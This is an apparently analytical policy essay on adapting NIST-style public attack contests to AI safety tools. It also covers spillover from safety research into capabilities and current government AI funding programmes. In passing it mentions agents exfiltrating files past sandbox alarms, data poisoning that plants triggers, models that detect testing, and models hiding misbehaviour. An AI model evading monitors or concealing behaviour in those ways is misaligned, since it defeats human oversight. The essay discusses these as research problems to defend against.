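Each user starts from the same public elliptic curve, a kind of equation, follows a secret path through a vast network of related curves, and publishes the curve where the path ends. Finding the path from its two ends appeared extremely hard, even for a quantum computer. But for both users to arrive at the same key, each also has to publish where the path sends certain points on the starting curve. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that this extra information could break some altered versions of the method, though not SIKE itself.

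On 5 July 2022 NIST chose its first four post-quantum designs and kept SIKE for another round of study. Less than four weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, published an attack. They used a theorem from 1997, by the mathematician Ernst Kani, to test a guess about the next part of the path without knowing the rest. In the smallest version of SIKE, one user's path has 137 steps with three choices at each, which gives

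3¹³⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁶⁵

possible paths. An attacker who can check each step separately needs at most about 3 × 137 = 411 tests.

Their program found the key in about an hour on a single processor core. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version, which the program did in six minutes. Longer keys could not fix the design because they slowed the attack only moderately. SIKE's own team soon declared the design insecure.

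### How much survival proves

SIKE's method had survived for eleven years, nearly five of them in the contest. How much that was worth depends on how likely the reviewers were to find a flaw if there was one. If *q* is the share of designs with a fatal flaw and *d* is the chance that review finds such a flaw, the chance that a surviving design is flawed is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

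Suppose half of all designs are flawed. If review catches 80% of the flawed designs, one that passes has a 17% chance of being flawed. If review catches only 20%, the chance is 44%. The length of the review matters less than how many people with the right skills try to break the design during that time. Few people knew SIKE's mathematics well, and the theorem used to break it came from a branch of mathematics that most cryptographers never used.

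In July 2020, after two rounds of review, NIST advanced 15 designs to the third round of its post-quantum contest. Within about two years, researchers had found severe attacks on three of them: SIKE, GeMSS and Rainbow. Rainbow was one of the seven finalists, and Ward Beullens broke its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. Researchers have found no comparable attack on the four designs that NIST chose in July 2022, so the contest did remove bad designs before people had to rely on them. But the attack on SIKE came only weeks after that choice, and NIST would have had to reverse its decision if it had picked SIKE.

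In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) argues that confidence in a cryptographic system should come from its withstanding rigorous scrutiny rather than from an absence of attacks. Researchers have attacked weakened versions of AES for more than 25 years, so they can see how far their best methods are from breaking the full cipher.

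### Why people attacked each other's designs

NIST paid no cash prizes, yet entrants worked hard to break rival designs. At the first AES conference, in August 1998, six cryptographers, four of whom had helped design competing ciphers, found a serious weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry. Breaking a cipher also builds a researcher's reputation, and Castryck and Decru's paper won the best-paper award at a leading cryptography conference. The red-teaming contests for AI models reward attackers too, but a cryptographer who breaks a rival's design also makes their own more likely to be chosen.

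The builders' reward is adoption. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that the wider federal deadline has moved from 2035 to 2030. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that ML-KEM, one of the 2024 standards, already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal and iMessage. By comparison, infrastructure operators have been slow to adopt the AI Cyber Challenge's systems.

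It is hard to say which of these incentives mattered most, since NIST never ran a similar contest with cash prizes for comparison. The farm shows, where medals had more effect than money, offer some support for non-cash incentives. Public review also finds only the breaks that someone wants to publish. An intelligence agency that breaks an entry may prefer to keep quiet so it can read other people's messages.

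### AI attacks on the chosen standards

In 2026 AI systems began finding flaws in the mathematics of cryptographic designs. Their first big success was against HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST had advanced to a third round on 14 May, after 18 months of evaluation (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round*, 2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in it that nobody had exploited. The attack reduced the work needed to break the smallest version, intended as a challenge for attackers, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

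HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack (The Hacker News, 2026). Human researchers had come close to finding it. Daan van Gent, who had worked on a similar attack, said that only one modest step was missing (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). AI has raised *d* in the formula above, so surviving a review by people alone is now weaker evidence of security.

HAWK was only a candidate. Of the standards that NIST chose through its contests, AI has affected these:

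- **AES.** Anthropic's model made the best attack on a weakened version 200 to 800 times faster. That version scrambles the data seven times instead of the full ten. The attack also needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take over a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Full AES remains unbroken.
- **ML-KEM and ML-DSA.** In results published on 30 November, Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of lattice on which these two post-quantum standards rely. Running it against the standards themselves is far beyond any foreseeable computer.

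The second result is the more worrying. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, the cost of the attack grows with the size *n* of each component roughly as

*n*^(*c* log *n*)

where *c* is a constant. This is much slower than the exponential growth that cryptographers had expected. But the two standards keep *n* at 256 and get more security by adding components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Older attacks would be cheaper, and those are already impractical.

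NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. According to Otto, Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, and CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. CIRG still advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that they had separately found other weaknesses, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public, but they did not mention AES or SHA-3. The NSA told organisations to list their public-key algorithms. This suggests that the weaknesses lie in older methods such as RSA or elliptic curves, which NIST did not choose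 through an open contest.

AI has not publicly broken any standard chosen this way, although it has weakened the theoretical case for two of them. The companies are keeping their methods secret, which is sensible while people replace the affected systems, but it prevents outsiders from checking how far the weaknesses extend.

### Could NIST's method work for AI safety tools?

Approval after public attack would work best for tools whose failure can be defined exactly. For example, an agency could define failure of a sandbox as an AI agent getting a marked file out without setting off an alarm. A successful attacker could then submit the code for the judges to run. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the attack on HAWK and check that it recovers keys. The AES result, by contrast, is only a calculation on paper, and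 two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Many safety properties, such as never deceiving the user, have no such definition. An agency could ask expert judges to decide whether an answer was deceptive, but whether a claimed break counted would then depend on their opinion, and rivals would have a reason to dispute every case.

Publication is also riskier for safety tools than for ciphers. A cipher can remain secure after its designers publish its full design, because each user has a secret key that can be changed. A monitor usually has no such key. An agency could publish the monitor's method and keep some settings secret, but outsiders would then be reviewing something slightly different from the tool in use.

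Time is a bigger obstacle. AES has not changed since 2001, so each failed attack adds to what people know about the same design. An AI monitor, however, has to deal with models that developers replace within months. The post-quantum contest took more than seven and a half years from its call to its first standards. A monitor reviewed for that long would win approval long after developers had retired the models it was built to watch. An agency should therefore approve a tool only for named models, and repeat the attacks when the tool or the model changes substantially.

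NIST could take years because nobody had a quantum computer able to break the older methods, although spies could already record encrypted messages to read later. Many dangerous AI capabilities, however, are already in use. If a contest brings a safety tool forward by 12 months but nobody may use it during an 18-month review, the tool arrives six months later than it would have without the contest. A better approach would allow provisional use alongside other safeguards while the public attacks continue.

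In line with this approach, CIRG encourages organisations to combine encryption schemes that rely on different mathematics and to make each one easy to replace. If two safeguards fail independently, each 10% of the time, both fail together only 1% of the time. Two monitors built on the same language model would often miss the same things, so combining them would not give this benefit.

AI could also shorten the review. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000, so an agency could commission similar attacks on ten safety tools for about $1 million. It should publish the unsuccessful attempts too, with the methods and effort spent on each. CIRG asks AI companies for the same information about encryption, because a tool that has survived a $100,000 attack deserves more trust than one that nobody has seriously tried to break.

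## How safety research can speed up AI in general

Government-funded safety research can bring a dangerous capability forward even if no attacker misuses the results. The research may make AI products more useful, show developers how to get more out of a model, or persuade customers to adopt AI sooner. People who gained skills in a safety contest may leave for capability work, and rival developers may take bigger risks once safeguards exist. Each effect adds to *a*, the number of months by which a program brings the capability forward.

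### Training from human feedback

The longest argument about such effects concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to give answers the second model rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he wanted AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

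Christiano defends this research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that researchers can't study the harder problems of controlling AI until someone has built the basic solutions and seen where they fail. He also thinks other people would have developed RLHF soon anyway, and that training a model on examples of good answers works nearly as well. His "wild" guess is that his own work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

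Oliver Habryka disputed this in the comments. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and said ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought the free and convenient chat window mattered more than RLHF. But he accepted that $10 billion might be 2–5% of all AI investment in 2023, and guessed that an increase of that size could bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks. He estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka replied that this money would go more directly into advanced AI than most investment does, and so count for three to five times as much. That would raise Christiano's one to two weeks to between three and ten.

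The evidence on how much RLHF contributed is thin. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". An outside observer had only guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Christiano saw modest differences between two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one with a simpler method. Other commenters noted that the two may also have differed in training data.

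One critic argued that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved little for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it is to blame for the extra capability. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that people have to quantify the harm and the benefit to compare them. He is right about this, but an agency that lowers its estimate of *a* because RLHF was coming anyway must also lower its estimate of *b*, the months by which the safeguard arrives sooner.

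Contest organisers can at least check for this spillover. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask safety researchers to report how their methods affect both safety and general capability. An organiser could test the same model's general capability before and after each entry changes it.

### Tests that get more out of a model

Testers have to get a model's best performance to find out whether it is dangerous. In late 2024 the UK's AISI opened a bounty for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts it through a task and handles errors. The institute offered to buy or license state-of-the-art scaffolds that improve performance at planning and coding, so that its tests would not underestimate the models. It expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test.

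Anyone with a better scaffold can get better work from the same model, so this part of the bounty paid for capability. Published test results can also show people how to get more from a model. AISI reported in 2026 that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, and criminals could use that finding too.

The spillover was probably tiny, though, because much of what the institute wanted was existing scaffolds adapted to its own test software, and AI companies spend far more on scaffolds than any bounty would. Weak testing also does harm. If testers with a poor scaffold don't discover until January that a model can break into hospital networks, when a good scaffold would have revealed it in September, defenders lose four months of preparation. The sensible compromise is to buy the best scaffolds and keep new ones private, which a public contest with a duty to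 publish would prevent.

### Reliability and earlier deployment

Customers put off buying AI that makes embarrassing mistakes. A safety tool that prevents those mistakes leads them to buy sooner, and the extra sales pay for more research. If Habryka is right about Sydney, RLHF worked partly in this way.

Christiano replies that holding back such improvements is like opposing a simpler tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn voters against new ones. He also expects a delay to be partly undone later, because people who underestimate AI will rush to invest once they see what it can do. This second reply was stronger when he wrote it, soon after ChatGPT appeared, than it is in late 2026, when few investors still need to be shown what AI can do.

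*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a stronger one arrives. Faster deployment can therefore both add to *a* and reduce what other safety projects achieve.

How much a safety tool speeds up AI in general depends heavily on which mistakes it prevents. Suppose a hospital's AI agent gets one appointment in 50 wrong, and once in a million tasks sends a patient's records to a stranger. Fixing the appointment errors would make the agent much easier to sell but wouldn't stop the leaks. Stopping only the leaks would help sales far less, because few buyers will ever have seen one. An agency that wants little spillover into general AI progress should fund protection against rare, serious failures, even though that is harder to score.

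### People who change jobs

Safety contests can train people for capability work, just as the DARPA driving races produced the leaders of Google's self-driving car project. Some of Christiano's former team at OpenAI later put RLHF into products. Habryka noted that before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other leading company with its own RLHF system, and that it was largely staffed by the same people.

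Counting every contestant who later joins a capability team would exaggerate the harm. If a contest trains 100 people and 40 of them join capability teams, but 30 of the 40 would have taken such jobs anyway, the contest has added ten. Some may also make their new employers more careful. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for a safety contest, so any estimate of the net harm is a guess. An agency could reduce the number who leave by offering finalists several years of research funding instead of a single large prize, so that they don't have to look for other work when the contest ends.

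### Rivals who take more risk

Drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and it usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Competition between AI developers could make the effect stronger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model of this competition by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three co-authors. In the model, each company chooses how powerful a system to deploy. More power improves its chance of beating its rivals but raises the risk of a disaster. A safety discovery makes every system less risky, and the companies then choose again.

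A simplified example shows the possible results. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% for each unit of performance, and companies deploy systems with a performance of 10, so the chance is 10%. Then a discovery halves the risk per unit:

| What the companies do next | Performance | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same performance | 10 | 5% |
| Raise it to a technical limit of 14 | 14 | 7% |
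| Double it | 20 | 10% |
| More than double it | 24 | 12% |

In the last row, the discovery makes everyone less safe. Modeling Cooperation considers that outcome possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice, because it needs a discovery that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the race. Losing only part of the benefit is much more plausible.

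Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, study two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster costs both states 1, and losing the race costs the loser an amount called enmity, between 0 and 1. In one numerical example, Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3 and the weaker version's chance of causing a disaster at 5% per attempt. One state starts ahead of the other. The table gives the safest behaviour that neither state has a reason to abandon, until one of them masters the technology completely:

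| Chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both always deploy it |
| About 17% to 20% | The state behind waits, and both deploy it only if they draw level |
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and deploy the weaker version if they draw level |

If safety research lowers the danger of the powerful version from 21% to 16%, both states start to pursue it. Each attempt then carries a 16% risk, up from the 5% they would have accepted before. But if research lowers the danger from 16% to 6%, their behaviour stays the same and the world is safer. In this example, overall risk is lowest when the powerful version is either very safe or so dangerous that neither state pursues it.

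Across these two models, the same few conditions decide whether better safety knowledge reduces total risk:

- **How much risk developers already take.** If they deploy the most powerful systems they can build, they can't respond to a safeguard by going further, and total risk falls. Cautious developers have more room to become reckless.
- **The size of the improvement.** A small one may only tempt developers across a threshold, while a large one outweighs their response.
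- **Enmity.** Bitter rivals are more dangerous to begin with, but safety research starts to pay off sooner because they are already taking the risk.
- **Regulation.** Where a regulator limits what companies may deploy, they can't trade the whole safety gain for performance.

The first condition oddly implies that safety research does the most good among companies that care least about safety. This assumes that those companies use the results. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, where p(doom) means the chance of an AI catastrophe, argues that reckless companies may reject even convincing safety research for financial reasons. Cautious companies would then bear its costs and fall behind. A safety tool that is cheap to run avoids much of this problem, so a contest should include running costs in each entry's score.

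Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) that subsidies to safety-conscious developers do not reliably promote safety unless those developers differ a lot from their competitors. Otherwise, the subsidy may mostly fund another company racing to build more capable AI.

More money for safety also doesn't stop companies from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in an illustrative scenario where racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. If all three instead followed a rule limiting the share used for capability research, it would fall to 4.1%. The figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check, but the gap between the two policies is very wide.

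### Redirecting research from dirty to clean

Governments have faced a similar problem with energy, where they want research to move from fossil fuels to clean alternatives. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) works out when a research subsidy can achieve this.

In the model, a fixed number of scientists each choose every year whether to improve clean or dirty technology, and they pick whichever is more profitable. When clean and dirty energy can easily replace each other, most customers buy the better one, so research on the more advanced technology pays better. Dirty technology starts ahead, attracts all the scientists and moves further ahead, until the environment collapses.

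If the two are equally easy to improve, the incentive is roughly

(profit from clean research) / (profit from dirty research) = (*C* / *D*)^((1 − *α*)(*ε* − 1))

Here *C* and *D* are the quality of clean and dirty technology, and *α* is the weight of machines in production. The elasticity of substitution, *ε*, measures how easily one kind of energy replaces the other. Suppose *α* is 1/3 and *ε* is 4, which makes the exponent 2. If clean technology is half as good as dirty technology, research on it earns a quarter as much. A government would have to raise the profits from clean research slightly more than fourfold to attract the scientists.

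If research then improved clean technology by 2% a year, it would catch up after about 35 years. Clean research would then pay better even without the subsidy, so the government could stop it. If the government waited until clean technology was only a quarter as good, it would have to multiply the profits from clean research by about 16 and keep paying for 70 years.

The result changes with *ε*:

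| How easily clean energy replaces dirty energy | Effect of a temporary research subsidy |
|---|---|
| Very easily (*ε* at least 1/(1 − *α*), or 1.5 in this example) | Can prevent disaster if the environment is healthy enough at the start |
| Fairly easily (*ε* between 1 and 1.5) | Redirects research, but dirty production keeps growing, so intervention must be permanent |
| Poorly, because people need both (*ε* below 1) | No lasting effect on research, and only an end to growth prevents disaster |

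The middle row includes a spillover similar to those in AI. Better clean technology makes the whole economy more productive, which makes machines cheaper for the dirty industry too.

Most AI safety tools belong nearer the bottom of the table than the top. A monitor doesn't replace the AI agent it watches the way a wind farm replaces a coal plant, and a company that buys more agents will want more monitors. One exception is a simple controller with a proof of safety that does a job someone would otherwise give to a general AI model. For most safety tools, though, an agency shouldn't expect one round of prizes to start an industry that overtakes capability research on its own.

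The model may also make subsidies look more effective for AI than they would be. It assumes a fixed number of scientists, so a subsidy that draws scientists into clean research also slows dirty research. Leading AI companies, however, can replace researchers who leave for safety work. Even for energy, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax alongside the subsidy. The AI equivalent of that tax would be a direct restriction on dangerous systems.

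### A small program in a very large industry

The best reply to worries about spillover is that a contest is too small to matter to the industry. According to IFP, safety research makes up around 2% of published AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. A $30 million program would equal 30% of that funding, but 0.015% of the $200 billion that Habryka gave as the low end of AI investment in 2023.

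In Gan's scenario, if the companies moved one more percentage point of all their computing power into capability research, the most advanced AI would arrive 0.11 months (about three days) sooner. No contest so far has had anywhere near that much computing power. Under the same assumptions, doubling the share used for safety from 5% to 10% would make safety learning about 21% faster.

However, spending is a poor measure of a single idea's influence. Christiano credited himself with a few tenths of a percent of all AI progress, far more than his share of the industry's spending. A small budget implies a small effect for the average project, but not for the occasional one that produces the next RLHF, and contests exist to find unusually good ideas.

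Another objection is that good safety researchers are scarce, so a contest may only move them between projects. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and a contest attracts 100, of whom 70 leave other safety projects to take part. Only 30 are new to the field, so it grows by 3% rather than 10%. If the contest's task is less useful than what the 70 were doing, the contest may even slow safety research overall.

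Evidence from earlier contests is mixed on whether they attract new people or divert effort from other work. Farm shows in Britain increased invention without a detectable loss in other fields, but they could draw on a whole country's engineers. DARPA's second driving race drew mostly new teams, but TrojAI, which is much closer to today's safety problems, attracted fewer outsiders than its organisers had hoped. An agency could check for diversion by asking entrants what they would otherwise be working on, and could give extra support to those from outside the field.

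Computing power can also be diverted to safety work, but this doesn't necessarily slow capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that a company can take the processors either from serving customers or from capability research. In its scenario, halving capability research would delay the most advanced AI by 4.1 months. But if a company donates computing time to a contest by serving fewer customers, the donation doesn't slow its capability work.

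These comparisons all depend on how fast the industry is moving without the program. METR, an independent evaluator that had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Perhaps 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI itself. The uncertainty is large. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

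When AI progress speeds up, a given spillover from safety research into capabilities matters less. If a contest publishes an idea that a company would have taken a month to find at the old pace, but would now find in about two weeks, the contest brings the capability forward by only two weeks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that models may hide misbehaviour and make progress hard to confirm, so safety research may not have sped up as much. In that case, the contest's contribution to safety keeps more of its value than its contribution to capabilities.

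Rapid AI progress is a problem for any slow contest. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for two years, roughly the length of the AI Cyber Challenge, models at the end of a contest would complete tasks about 100 times as long as those at the start could. A safety tool designed for the earlier models might no longer work by then.

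### The test with the spillovers included

A program still shortens the exposure period only if *b* exceeds *a*, but both now have several parts:

*a* = *m* + *u* + *t* + *d* + *p* + *r*

*b* = *g* − *w*

Each part of *a* is the number of months by which one factor brings the capability forward. The factors are direct misuse of published tools (*m*), more useful methods (*u*), testing (*t*), earlier deployment (*d*), people who change jobs (*p*) and rivals who take more risk (*r*). In the second line, *g* is the number of months by which the contest itself brings the safeguard forward, and *w* is the delay caused by taking researchers away from other work on that safeguard. An evaluator must count each gain only once. If RLHF made ChatGPT more useful and OpenAI therefore released it sooner, the weeks gained belong under *u* or *d*, not both.

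In a hypothetical example, hospitals are about to use AI agents that an attacker can trick into leaking patients' records. A monitor that could stop this would normally arrive 18 months after the agents. Two contests aim to protect the records. The first gives every team the same recordings of agents and scores only the leaks they catch. The second scores how many hospital tasks an agent completes without any error. Its winners also produce a monitor, but they spend most of their effort fixing routine mistakes, so hospitals start using agents five months sooner.

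| Months | Contest in catching leaks | Contest in general reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse (*m*) | 0.5 | 0 |
| More useful methods (*u*) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Testing (*t*) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Earlier deployment (*d*) | 1 | 5 |
| People who change jobs (*p*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rivals who take more risk (*r*) | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Capability brought forward (*a*)** | **2.5** | **8** |
| Safeguard brought forward by the contest (*g*) | 10 | 10 |
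| Delay from withdrawn researchers (*w*) | 2 | 2 |
| **Safeguard brought forward overall (*b*)** | **8** | **8** |
| **Exposure, previously 18 months** | **12.5** | **18** |

Both contests produce the monitor eight months early. The leak-detection contest shortens patients' exposure by 5.5 months, while the reliability contest leaves it at 18 months and makes it start sooner. If the reliability contest brought deployment forward by six months, patients would be exposed for a month longer than without it. Such a forecast cannot be trusted to the month, since Christiano and Habryka could not agree within several weeks on the effect of one well-known method.

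Most of the difference comes from earlier deployment, which a health regulator can control. If hospitals could not give an agent access to patients' records until it ran an approved monitor, even a more reliable agent would have to wait for the monitor. The reliability contest would then bring the protected agents into use eight months sooner, with no exposure if the monitor worked.

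## What governments are paying for now

In late 2026, governments fund both AI capability and AI safety, mostly through separate programs. The European Union and South Korea reward teams for building powerful general models, and the US Department of Energy pays for new uses of AI in science. For safety, DARPA has two programs, AI Forge and CLARA, and Britain funds research through its AI Security Institute and its research agency ARIA. Most of these programs are more like research grants than the AI Cyber Challenge was, because officials choose among proposals and pay the winners before there are results to measure.

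| Program | Aim | Reward | Size | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge | A general model of over 400 billion parameters | Computing time for one winner | Up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year | Openly available model |
| South Korea's national model contest | Korean models close to the world's best | Computing time and data, with teams dropped in stages | Five teams at first, two by 2027 | First-round models published |
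| US Genesis Mission | Faster science with AI | Project funding in two phases | 297 projects in the first year, and $159 million for 12 awards in October 2026 | Set by each award |
| AI Forge | Interpretability, control and resistance to attack, for national security | One-year research awards, plus computing time and model access | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | Permissive open-source licence |
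| CLARA | AI that can prove its answers | Staged funding and two small prizes | Up to $2 million per team | Open-source software |

### National models in Europe and South Korea

The EU opened its contest in February 2026 and gave applicants two months. EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the shared supercomputers, describes the goal as a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model should outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). EUROPA's model will cover all 24 official EU languages, and anyone will be able to use it.

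Neither announcement mentions a safety condition, such as outside testing before release. EUROPA must obey the EU's AI Act in any case, but the Act's strictest duties for general models may not apply. Those duties include testing the model against attack and reporting serious incidents. They cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations is

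6 × (parameters active at a time) × (tokens in the training data)

where a token is a word or part of one. A model that uses all 400 billion parameters for every token would cross the line after about 4.2 trillion tokens. But EuroHPC JU suggests a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters work on each token. With 40 billion active, the model would need about 42 trillion tokens to cross it. DeepSeek trained V3, a model of this type with 671 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion. EUROPA could therefore meet the contest's size requirement and stay below the threshold, although the Commission can also put a model in the stricter group by its own decision.

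The Commission could easily have added a condition of its own by releasing the last quarter of the computing time only after independent testers had examined a partly trained model. This would matter more for EUROPA than for a company's private model, because nobody can undo an open release.

South Korea's contest shows how a government can enforce such a condition. Its science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to review them about every six months until two remained. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In the first review, in January 2026, Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but the ministry dropped it because its model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry had made independence from foreign models a requirement that no score could offset. An agency could make passing a safety test the same kind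 of requirement. Without such a requirement, a team facing elimination in six months has good reason to put off safety work that earns no points.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to Northwestern Now's *Northwestern projects receive Genesis Mission funding* (2026). The first selections, in July 2026, covered nearly 300 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 second-phase awards averaging about $13 million. One team will build a computer simulation of a fusion device, another will map underground reservoirs for geothermal power, and a third will improve tools for designing enzymes.

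Most of this money probably does little to speed up dangerous capabilities. A better model of a geothermal reservoir, for example, doesn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Enzyme design is riskier, since tools for designing biological molecules can help both drug makers and people who want to do harm. An agency could address this risk by requiring a security review for the few projects that need one, which would cost far less than a separate safety program.

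Genesis also gets unpaid help from companies, which contribute in the hope of future revenue (Host 2026, *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). A safety program could attract similar contributions if companies expected the government to buy the resulting tools, but so far few agencies have given them reason to expect that.

### AI Forge

DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out 15 research challenges in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. AI control means keeping a system within the limits its operators set, even if the system is untrustworthy. Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working properly while someone attacks it. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed AI Forge with a centre for AI standards at NIST. They began with a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than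 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

Many of the challenges resemble problems that came up in earlier contests. One is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of actions, without access to the model's internals. Another is to keep a model safe after someone has slipped a few poisoned files into its training data, which is how an attacker might plant the kind of trigger that TrojAI's teams searched for. A third is to design evaluations that still predict a model's behaviour when the model can detect that it is being tested. DARPA argues that companies neglect such problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. If that is right, they are good candidates for public money, since prizes have historically added most where buyers would pay little for the result.

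Under DARPA's AI Forge program, a university may submit one five-page proposal per cycle, on one challenge. Selected teams present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", and a governing council picks the winners. Each winner then has 12 months before demonstrating its results to the council. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million or higher per project. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, lists a first-cycle cap of $1.5 million, including overheads. Winners also receive computing time and access to AI models in addition to this funding.

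The first awards are hard to find. In late August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. In late November its front page still listed no awards, but the page also described a schedule for 23 October as forthcoming, so it may have been out of date.

By then DARPA had also replaced the 15 challenges with nine. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* groups the nine under four headings, including a new one for assurance, meaning evidence that a system deserves trust for a particular job. One of the challenges is to control AI systems that do research on their own. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months, which is sensible given how fast models are improving.

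AI Forge's weak point is how it judges projects. The council chooses teams by their proposals and then watches demonstrations, which a team can design to show its tool at its best. AI Forge could follow TrojAI and ask NIST to test each finished tool on models its developers haven't seen. That would cost little compared with the awards and would let the council compare projects that tackled the same challenge.

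### Proofs as an entry requirement

DARPA's CLARA program combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software applies explicit rules and can show each step. Machine learning can handle messy data but makes mistakes that are hard to explain. Explicit rules are easy to check, but they are hard to write for complicated problems, so DARPA wants systems that learn from data and can also prove their answers.

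Benjamin Grosof, who manages the program, sets out the scoring criteria in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026). Each team's system must be fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than the best existing method's. A person must also be able to follow the proof, so each step may break down into no more than ten smaller ones. Computing time must stay manageable as the problem grows, which is the hardest requirement to combine with the others.

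Suppose a system has to reason about 600 uncertain yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 600 vehicles is civilian. To store a probability for every possible combination, it would need

2⁶⁰⁰ > 10¹⁸⁰

numbers, which no computer could hold. If the facts fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the system can handle each group separately and needs only

60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440

numbers. The saving depends on the groups really being independent. If vehicles in two different groups belong to the same convoy, the arithmetic will be correct and the conclusion may still be wrong. A proof can't be better than the assumptions it starts from.

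CLARA's scoring mostly treats accuracy as a minimum and proof as the goal, which limits the reward for general ability. The scoring isn't purely about safety, because a second measure requires the combined system to make correct decisions more reliably than systems built in the usual way. Teams propose their own task and the benchmark to beat, and DARPA's evaluators check the results. A team might pick a task where existing methods are poor, so the evaluators need to be strict about the comparison.

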